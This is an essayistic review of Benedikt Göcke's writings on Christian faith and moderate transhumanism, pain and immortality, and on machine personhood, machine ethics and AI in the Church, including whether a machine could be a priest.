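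Both objections are strong against uploading but fairly weak against implants. They suggest that Göcke permits too much if "the transhumanist agenda" includes life in cyberspace, as it does in the 2018 introduction. His permission is much easier to defend if the agenda includes only cyborgs who keep a living body.

### What Christians should accept

Christians may be free to do something without having any reason to do it, so the duty needs moral premises of its own. Göcke's chapter in *Designobjekt Mensch* is fairly explicit about where they come from. He concludes that the arguments against moderate transhumanism do not fully convince, and that there are good reasons for it at least within a utilitarian ethics of well-being. The 2021 chapter supplies a more detailed account of what makes a life good, again on behalf of transhumanists. Together the assumptions are roughly these:

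1. Self-conscious life is valuable in itself, so it is better that it exists than that it does not.
2. Its value depends on the abilities to think, will and feel, and on the health of body and mind. The more of these a person has, the better that person's life is.
3. We ought to make lives better where we can.
4. Technology is a suitable way to do it, and no moral objection outweighs the gain.

Few people would dispute the first. Göcke and Sindermann support it by pointing out that without conscious beings nobody could know the truth, love anyone or do good, and the universe would run down to its end without anyone noticing how pointless it was.

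The second is the weakest. More willpower improves the life of someone who wants to stop drinking, but it can make a cruel person worse. Intelligence also does not reliably make people happier. The goods Göcke and Sindermann have in mind are truth, love and right action. An ability is only a means to these, so enhancement could make everyone more capable without making anyone's life better.

The third assumption divides Christians. Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that some acts are wrong whatever good they achieve, so a Catholic will not accept a duty to enhance simply because utilitarians do. But Göcke does not need all of utilitarianism. Christians already think they ought to heal the sick, and a treatment that prevented dementia would be hard to refuse on principle. The question is harder when nobody is ill. A utilitarian thinks we have the same kind of reason to raise a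 healthy person's well-being as to restore a sick person's, but someone who thinks only in terms of healing may see no duty to enhance the healthy.

The critique from Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, concerns this moral foundation. *Transhumanism and Christianity* examines Göcke's arguments and then turns to Ratzinger's criticism of the modern idea of freedom, which he thought was no longer tied to any truth about what human beings are. Without such a standard, people can treat themselves as raw material, which leads to the technological "new man". The essay contrasts this new man with Ratzinger's picture of Jesus Christ as the "man of the future". A Christian who accepts that picture already knows the goal of human development and would see no place for engineers to design another.

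Göcke's general position implies a partial answer to the point about freedom, because his case rests on well-being. Among the contributors to *Designobjekt Mensch*, Stefan Sorgner relies most on individual freedom. He wants people to have the greatest possible liberty to use new technology as they see fit, so Ratzinger's criticism applies more directly to him. But an ethics of well-being also requires an account of what human beings are for, since what is good for them depends on it, and on this point the criticism does apply to Göcke.

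The idea that Christ is the future of humanity is a weaker objection to moderate transhumanism. Better eyesight makes nobody more or less like Christ. The objection is serious against those transhumanists who present enhancement as the fulfilment of human life, as some do.

Katharina Klöcker, another theologian in the 2018 book, has a related worry, though her position is closer to Göcke's. She rejects the traditional natural-law ethics that derives commands and prohibitions from human nature, and she describes human beings as co-creators of themselves. But she thinks autonomy means making the accidents of life part of a life one chooses. In her view, people who tried to eliminate every accident could end up as biological puppets. Moderate enhancement does not obviously lead to this, since a person with a stronger immune system would still face many accidents.

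### The cyborg who knows no natural death

Göcke ends *Christian Cyborgs* with a test case, an immortal Christian cyborg. Technology has replaced or repaired so much of her body that she will not die of old age or disease. Göcke argues that her existence has no effect on the Christian hope of immortality in the presence of God. Critics might think that she makes that hope pointless, because she already has the eternal life that other believers are waiting for.

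The immortal cyborg is more relevant to whether enhancement is permitted than to whether it is a duty. It is unclear whether a life without natural death counts as a quantitative improvement, so an argument for moderate enhancement might not support pursuing it. Göcke only needs to show that such a life would not contradict the Christian faith.

His answer depends on distinguishing two meanings of "immortality". The cyborg goes on living in the created world, whereas Christians hope for eternal life with God, which theologians treat under eschatology, the doctrine of the last things. More time in the world, however much, is not the same good as eternal life with God.

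The cyborg is also not strictly immortal. She would not die *naturally*, but she could still be killed, for example by falling off a mountain. If accidents and violence killed one in every two thousand such cyborgs each year, they would live for about 2,000 years on average, and fewer than one in a hundred would reach 10,000. The universe will not support them for ever either, so she would eventually face death like everyone else and need the same hope.

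A theologian could object that Christians reach God by dying, so a cyborg who prolongs her life delays what she hopes for. But the same objection would apply to every patient who accepts a blood transfusion, and no church that runs a hospital opposes transfusions. The apostle Paul also told the Christians in Corinth that not all of them would die, although all would be changed. If God can give eternal life to people still alive at the end of the world, a cyborg among them would present no new difficulty.

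The New Testament also counts against the claim that finitude is essential to being human. Christians believe that people who rise from the dead are still human and will not die again, so mortality can hardly be part of what makes someone human, although having a body may be.

This defence leaves out how such a long life would affect the person living it. Hope is an attitude as well as a doctrine, and someone who expects another thousand good years may stop thinking about God. Ron Cole-Turner's chapter in *Designobjekt Mensch* explains why this could matter. He traces transhumanism back to the Christian call to put off the "old man" and become a new one. Transhumanists want to prolong and improve the self they have, whereas Christians traditionally hope to let go of the earthly self and receive another. The cyborg can in principle let go of her earthly self, but her way of life encourages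 her to keep it.

### Does transhumanism have its own story of salvation?

In *Is Moderate Transhumanism Compatible with Christian Faith?*, the theologian Michael Agerbo Mørch (2026) argues that separating creation from eschatology is a mistake. He reads Göcke as considering the aims of transhumanism irrelevant to Christian faith because they concern creation, not eschatology. Mørch objects that transhumanism inherently includes a story about what people need saving from and where history is going, and that this story conflicts with the Christian one. He also objects that keeping creation and eschatology apart is dualistic.

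In their introduction, Göcke and Meier-Hamidi support Mørch on the facts. They write that transhumanists attract attention by promising salvation, such as immortality within reach, unlimited pleasure and release from the flesh, and that some use openly religious language. Daniel Came goes further in the same book, calling transhumanism an immortality myth for a secular age. Klaus Müller, who supervised Göcke's theology thesis, warns that seeking the completion of human life in this world recalls the dangers of totalitarian systems.

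Göcke's best reply is that he is assessing a thesis, while Mørch is assessing a movement. A Christian can accept a vaccine from a doctor who believes that medicine will one day abolish death, without sharing that belief. Similarly, someone can want an implant that restores memory without expecting it to bring salvation. Mørch's word "inherently" is therefore too strong for the moderate thesis, which concerns only improving properties that people already have. It is much more plausible when applied to posthumanism, which aims to escape the body.

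The charge of dualism is harder to answer. Christians traditionally expect God to raise this body and renew this world, so what people do to their bodies can hardly be irrelevant to that hope. Göcke could say that God can raise a cyborg as easily as anyone else. That is true and keeps the hope intact, but it shows only that enhancement cannot prevent salvation. Mørch could accept this and still hold that Christians should judge enhancement by the kind of life they expect God to complete. The charge is also awkward for Göcke because he admires Krause, whose panentheism makes the history of the world part of the life of God.

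### Compassion and pain

Göcke also published *Transhumanism and Compassion* in the *Journal of Posthuman Studies* in the same year as *Designobjekt Mensch*. Compassion would give him a narrower moral basis than a duty to maximise well-being, and one that more Christians share. Because compassion is a response to suffering, it gives us a strong reason to cure a painful disease but hardly any reason to make a contented person cleverer. A duty founded on compassion would therefore bring moderate transhumanism closer to ordinary medicine.

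It also treats pain as the central case. Many transhumanists want to abolish suffering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Göcke and Sindermann quote, wrote that the roots of suffering "are planted deep in your brain" and that weeding them out will require advanced skills and instruments.

To assess this aim, Göcke and Sindermann first ask what pain is. Pain seems paradoxical because we speak of it as a physical thing located in, say, the foot, but also treat it as a mental state that only the sufferer can feel. They resolve this by comparing pain with perception. When someone sees a red apple, the apple is red and the experience is not. Likewise, the pain is a mental state, and the location belongs to the damage it represents. This representation can be more or less detailed. A child may notice only a stabbing feeling in the stomach, while a doctor with the same condition recognises an inflamed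 appendix. It can also be wrong, as when a problem elsewhere in the body causes a pain that seems to come from the foot.

Pain is useful because an organism that notices damage can respond to it and is more likely to survive. This alone would not justify keeping pain, because engineers might replace it with a painless warning signal. But people would have to be unable to ignore that signal, and pain is hard to ignore partly because it is unpleasant.

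The companion article, *A Life Without Pain?* (2021), examines the existential and moral significance of pain and reaches a firmer conclusion: we could eliminate pain completely only by also eliminating the possibility of an authentic and self-conscious life. This limit to enhancement follows from the transhumanists' own starting point and does not depend on God's plan or the sanctity of human biology. If self-conscious life gives us a reason to improve human beings, an improvement that destroys it defeats its own purpose.

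The conclusion is open to doubt if "pain" means only bodily pain. A few people are born unable to feel it. They often injure themselves badly, but they are self-conscious and nobody would call their lives inauthentic. Göcke and Sindermann can reply that they count damage to the mind as well as to the body. Someone who could feel no grief when a friend died would arguably not have loved the friend as we do. This reply is compatible with relieving even a great deal of pain, but not with removing it completely.

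The article's conclusion also raises a difficulty for Christians, because the Book of Revelation promises a world without death, mourning or pain. If a life entirely without pain cannot be authentic and self-conscious, it is hard to see how life with God could be. To avoid this difficulty, the article needs to distinguish between being able to feel pain and actually feeling it. Technology that removed the ability would change what a person can care about, whereas the saved might keep the ability and have nothing left to grieve over.

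## Artificial intelligence, machine persons and the Church

Göcke's case for enhancement is about what people may do to themselves. With artificial intelligence, people might also build something that has moral claims of its own. Göcke wrote about this possibility mainly between 2019 and 2021, first alone and then with several colleagues.

In *The Ideals of Humanity in the Light of Synthetic Biology and Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the theological journal *Concilium*, Göcke (2019) expects that we will very soon be able to alter human biology and our environment, and that AI will radically transform individual and social life. He argues that to direct these changes we need comprehensive philosophical and theological theories of humanity's place and development in the universe. Such theories would give us ideals, and we could judge each use of a technology by whether it helps realise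 them. Hogan, Becka and Vila-Chã, who edited the journal issue, report in *Tecnología* that he also treats machine learning as a milestone and thinks it should make us reconsider what a human being is.

Krause's influence on the essay is plausible but not established. The title recalls his *Urbild der Menschheit*, which translators have rendered as the "ideal" of humanity, and he also wanted a theory of the universe before setting out ideals. But neither the essay's abstract nor the editors' summary mentions him, and a Thomist or a Marxist could also insist on starting with such a theory.

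The demand is rather strong. Governments with very different worldviews agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but they only had to agree on what to avoid. Enhancement requires some idea of what would count as better, and Göcke is right that engineers cannot supply it. But citizens of a modern state will not all accept one comprehensive theory, so any ideals that guide policy would have to be ones that people with different worldviews can reach.

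### Could a machine be an end in itself?

Göcke edited the collection *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) with Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten, who heads the chair "Individual and Technology" at RWTH Aachen University. The book grew out of a conference called "When Robots Think", held in Münster in November 2018, and has parts on consciousness, superintelligence, ethics, robots and society. The part on robots includes Göcke's own chapter, "Could Artificial General Intelligence be an End-In-Itself?", along with chapters by Carmen Krämer on whether robots can have dignity and David Gunkel on whether they can and should have rights. Göcke asks what we might owe to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the general range of human intellectual abilities.

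For Kant, an end in itself is a being that nobody may treat merely as a means. Kant contrasts price with dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, as one dishwasher can replace another. Persons have dignity and no equivalent, because they can set their own ends and bind themselves to a moral law that they recognise through their own reason.

Göcke and the theologian Lukas Brand connect this with machines in *Über die Notwendigkeit einer Maschinenethik* (On the Necessity of a Machine Ethics), their chapter in Krenn, Hunt and Parycek's collection *(Un)ergründlich?* (2020). If engineers succeeded in giving a machine free will and phenomenal consciousness, so that there was something it was like to be that machine, and if they convinced all the sceptics of this, the machine would have the same moral rights and duties as a human being. Someone who accepts both this and Kant's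 account can argue as follows:

1. A being is an end in itself if it can set its own ends and act for moral reasons.
2. This takes free will, and Brand and Göcke would add consciousness.
3. General intelligence is the ability to solve the range of problems that human beings can solve. A system might have this ability without being free or conscious.
4. So an AGI would not be an end in itself merely because its intelligence was general.
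5. An AGI that was also free and conscious would be an end in itself, and nobody would be entitled to use it merely as a tool.

Lott and Hasselberger (2024), in *Why AGI could not be (just) a tool*, reject the third step. They argue that anything with truly general, human-level intelligence could lead its own life, with its own purposes and an ordered hierarchy of goals. If so, companies' hope of building an AGI and simply using it is incoherent. A defender of the third step can answer that a system might solve any problem we gave it but want nothing when it had no problem to solve. Whether such a system would have "truly general" intelligence is partly a matter of definition, but the moral question depends on whether it has purposes of its own.

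Göcke's opposition to physicalism does not settle whether a machine could be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers also rejects physicalism but thinks a silicon copy of a brain would have the same experiences as the original. He imagines a switch between part of someone's brain and a chip that does the same job. If the chip produced different experiences, flipping the switch repeatedly could make red things look blue and then red again. But the person would notice nothing, because everything that affects what they think and say would stay the same. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experiences would not change. Stefan Reining revisits this argument in his chapter in the 2020 volume.

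Free will may be the greater obstacle for Göcke. He appeals to freedom in reply to the problem of evil, which makes sense only if nothing settles in advance what a free being will choose. Otherwise, God could have made free beings who always chose well. An ordinary computer's program and inputs settle what it does, and a random number generator would add chance rather than choice. On a more modest view, acting freely means acting on one's own reasons without compulsion, a condition a machine could meet more easily.

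If a machine did meet the conditions, its owner could no longer sell it, or delete it to save electricity. Copying the machine would not make it any less of an end in itself. Kant held that a person has no equivalent, and an exact copy looks like one, but if someone could duplicate a human being, killing the original would still be murder. Political rights would be harder to settle, because a machine with the same rights as a citizen could copy itself ten thousand times before an election, and each copy could claim a vote.

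Some philosophers think it is a mistake to begin with conditions. In *Review of Artificial Intelligence*, John-Stewart Gordon (2021) discusses the volume and cites two of them, Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, who hold that moral standing depends on how we relate to a being. We have no direct access to anyone else's consciousness, and few people wait for proof that a dog is conscious before they treat it kindly. This is a good point about how we decide, but our relationships are a poor guide to who deserves concern, since people have loved dolls and enslaved other people.

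The relational view does expose a weakness in what Brand and Göcke say about sceptics. There will always be sceptics, but if a machine can suffer, we have moral obligations to it whether or not they are convinced.

### Why machines might need an ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how artificial systems should behave when their decisions affect people, and how to build them to behave that way. Brand and Göcke defend it against the objection that a machine is always just a tool under its user's control. If that were true, an ethics for the people who make and use machines would be enough.

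Brand and Göcke reply that machine learning has changed the facts. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, contained chess experts' knowledge in algorithms, and a close analysis could in principle have predicted its moves. AlphaGo, a later program that learned the board game Go, used strategies against the champion Lee Sedol that experts had not seen in the game's 3,000-year history, so its programmers could not have put them there. Brand and Göcke call such a system autonomous in the weak sense that its individual actions originate with it, because nobody deliberately programmed them. They rightly deny that it is autonomous in Kant's sense, since AlphaGo found new ways to win but did not choose winning as its goal.

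Weak autonomy is enough to raise moral problems. Suppose the brakes of a self-driving car fail as it approaches a group of people, and it can avoid them only by endangering its passengers or someone else on the street. Whether or not the car experiences this as a dilemma, lives depend on what it does, and there is no time for a person to take over. This argument assumes nothing controversial about the mind, so even someone certain that no machine will ever be conscious can accept it.

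To explain what it would mean for a machine to act morally, Brand and Göcke adopt three categories from the philosopher James Moor:

- An implicit moral agent prevents wrongdoing through its design. A car with a built-in alcohol test will not start for a drunk driver, but the foresight is entirely the designer's.
- An explicit moral agent applies a standard for evaluating actions across many situations. On that basis it may refuse a human order. The standard could be Kant's categorical imperative, the greatest total happiness, or a set of rules like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which specialists no longer consider workable.
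- A full moral agent can also give reasons for its judgements. Without consciousness and free will, machines fall short of this.

Most work in machine ethics aims at the second kind. Brand and Göcke think virtue ethics may suit learning machines especially well, because people also acquire virtues by practice. But the parallel leaves out part of what Aristotle meant by virtue. A generous person gives gladly and for the right reasons, so someone who gives only to win approval is not yet generous. Training that rewards a machine for acceptable behaviour might produce something more like the person who gives for approval.

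Brand and Göcke's argument about responsibility is less convincing. They argue that people will refuse to use autonomous systems if we blame users for harm they could not foresee, and that nobody will build them if we blame manufacturers. They conclude that a society that wants such systems, for dangerous work or to reduce road deaths, must either carry the risk collectively or hold the AI itself responsible. But under German law a dog's owner can be liable for a bite that nobody foresaw, and people still keep dogs and insure them. It is also unclear how a weakly autonomous machine could be held responsible, since it has no money to pay damages and cannot regret what it did. Brand and Göcke add that a society must prevent the development of autonomous systems where it cannot accept them, for instance in the courts or in war.

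### Superintelligence, and who is steering

The chapter with Brand sets aside both superintelligence and human-level general AI as speculative for now. A year later, *Anthropologie der Digitalisierung* (2021), Göcke and Grössl's introduction to a special issue of a theological journal, states that a superintelligence far exceeding human knowledge and power to act is possible in principle and could have grave consequences for humanity. The two positions are compatible, because something can be possible and still be too remote to plan for. But Göcke and Grössl also list "Is the development of a superintelligence possible?" among the questions for philosophers, so they may not have considered the matter closed. They give no date or probability and don't explain how people might lose control of such a system. They mention the possibility mainly to show why philosophers need to clarify concepts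 such as intelligence and consciousness.

Göcke and Grössl are more specific about nearer dangers. They define digitalisation as the increasing representation of the world people live in as data that machines can read. People can learn new facts about nature and society from the resulting models, but others can use the same models to deceive and manipulate the people represented in them. They think we cannot have the knowledge without this danger. They also warn about military drones that kill human targets automatically. They point out that a digital model, like every model, leaves out some of what it represents, which matters when an institution uses a person's data to make decisions about that person.

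The introduction is fairly hopeful about politics. It argues that society as a whole can still steer the technology, locally and globally, and notes that the technology's possibilities are far from exhausted. That means there is still something to steer, but it doesn't show that governments can do so while companies and states compete to be first, and the introduction does not discuss how they would.

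All these texts predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and their examples are mostly board games and self-driving cars. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved famous conjectures in mathematics. Today it would be hard to leave general AI out of a chapter on machine ethics on the grounds that it is speculative. The argument from weak autonomy has become stronger, since an agent that works alone for hours takes many steps that nobody planned. None of this shows that the systems are conscious or free, so whether they are ends in themselves is about as open a question as it was in 2020.

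Göcke appears to have said little in public about AI from 2023 to 2026, when his main publication was the book on God's existence. Index Theologicus' entry *Göcke, Benedikt Paul 1981-* lists "Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)" and "Digitalisierung" among his newest publications but gives no date for either. They appear directly above his 2018 and 2019 collections on theology as a science, so they may not be recent.

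### Salvation and the priesthood

The theological part of the 2021 introduction is its most original, and it consists mostly of questions. Göcke and Grössl start from the Christian belief that God created the world for the sake of human beings, so that they could freely choose a loving communion with God. In the traditional view, human beings are the only creatures who are free, rational and self-conscious. If the best arguments showed that some machines are self-conscious too, theologians would have to revise their understanding of creation. They would also have to work out whether AI could share in salvation and join the community of believers, and in what role.

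Göcke and Grössl assert only that conditional claim. They ask whether machines could live in loving communion with God, whether machines could give or receive sacraments, and whether technology might even be key to human redemption, but they do not say that any machine is conscious or that God would save one.

A footnote compares these questions with those in Göcke's 2014 essay on extraterrestrial life. The central difficulty is the same in both cases. Christians believe that God became human to save human beings, and Gregory of Nazianzus, a fourth-century bishop, argued that Christ did not heal what he did not take on. A machine has even less in common with Jesus than an alien would, since it is not born and has no flesh. But the apostle Paul wrote to the Romans that creation itself will be set free from decay. *Apostle to the Machines?* (2025), a later thought experiment about Paul's gospel,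 finds that the gospel leaves open the possibility that sentient machines could be saved.

Such a machine would also need something to be saved from. A machine without free will could cause harm but not sin. Free will would help make the machine an end in itself, and would also make it capable of guilt.

Göcke and Grössl think the question is useful even if no machine is ever conscious, because it makes theologians reconsider what serving in the Church requires. Their example is the priesthood. The Catholic Church ordains only baptised men, and in 2005 the Vatican told seminaries not to admit men with "deep-seated homosexual tendencies". Göcke and Grössl's argument runs:

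1. Suppose we concluded that a machine could take on the tasks of a priest.
2. The machine has no biological sex and no natural sexual preferences.
3. Then a biological sex and particular sexual preferences are not necessary conditions for the priesthood.

A single priest without a feature would indeed prove that priests do not need it, but the argument moves from a priest's tasks to the office itself. Catholic women already teach the faith, visit the sick and distribute communion, and the Vatican does not conclude that they could be priests. The example therefore has to concern what only a priest can do, such as consecrating the bread and wine or absolving sins. A theologian who believes that only a man can do these things will deny that a machine could. Göcke and Grössl do not claim that a machine could, so they do not yet disagree with this theologian.

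A second gap is that a sexless machine in the priesthood would prove that a priest need not be male, but not that a woman can be a priest, because the machine is not a woman either. Someone could consistently admit machines and exclude women, but they would have to give up one of the main reasons the Vatican gave in 1976 for excluding women, which is that the priest represents Christ at the altar and should resemble him as a man. They could argue instead that Jesus chose only men as his apostles, but that argument excludes machines as well.
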